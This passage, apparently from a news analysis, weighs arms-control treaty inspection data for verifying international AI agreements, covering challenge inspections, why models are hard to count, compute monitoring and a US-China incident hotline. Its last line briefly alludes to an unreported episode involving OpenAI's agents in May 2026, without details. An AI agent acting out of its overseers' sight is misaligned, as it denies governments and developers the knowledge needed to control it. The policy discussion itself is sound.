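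International bodies accounted for only 21% of all the mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating and are the most confrontational kind. They also tended to get access to wider areas, while countries inspecting each other looked closely at particular items.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing their own relationship with each AI developer while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. The advice is reasonable, but the treaty data do little to support its first half. None of the 99 mechanisms involved a government and a company it can regulate, a relationship unlike that between two rival states. Two countries also mostly inspect each other, which is unsurprising because their only alternative is to invite a third party. The project did not measure which inspections caught cheating,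 and 13 challenge inspections are too few to prove much. Even so, the pattern suggests that an agreement among many countries would benefit from a neutral inspector when one accuses another.

AI is harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can count launchers and watch a factory gate, but a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives, and a developer can sell an older model while keeping a better one secret. Large data centres are easier to find, so a treaty might limit or monitor computing power first. Inspectors would then need to find out what the computers were doing without seeing either country's secrets, which is much harder than counting data centres.

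The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline needs no inspectors, but each country can pass on only what its developers have noticed and admitted. In May 2026, for example, the United States would have had nothing to report about OpenAI's agents.
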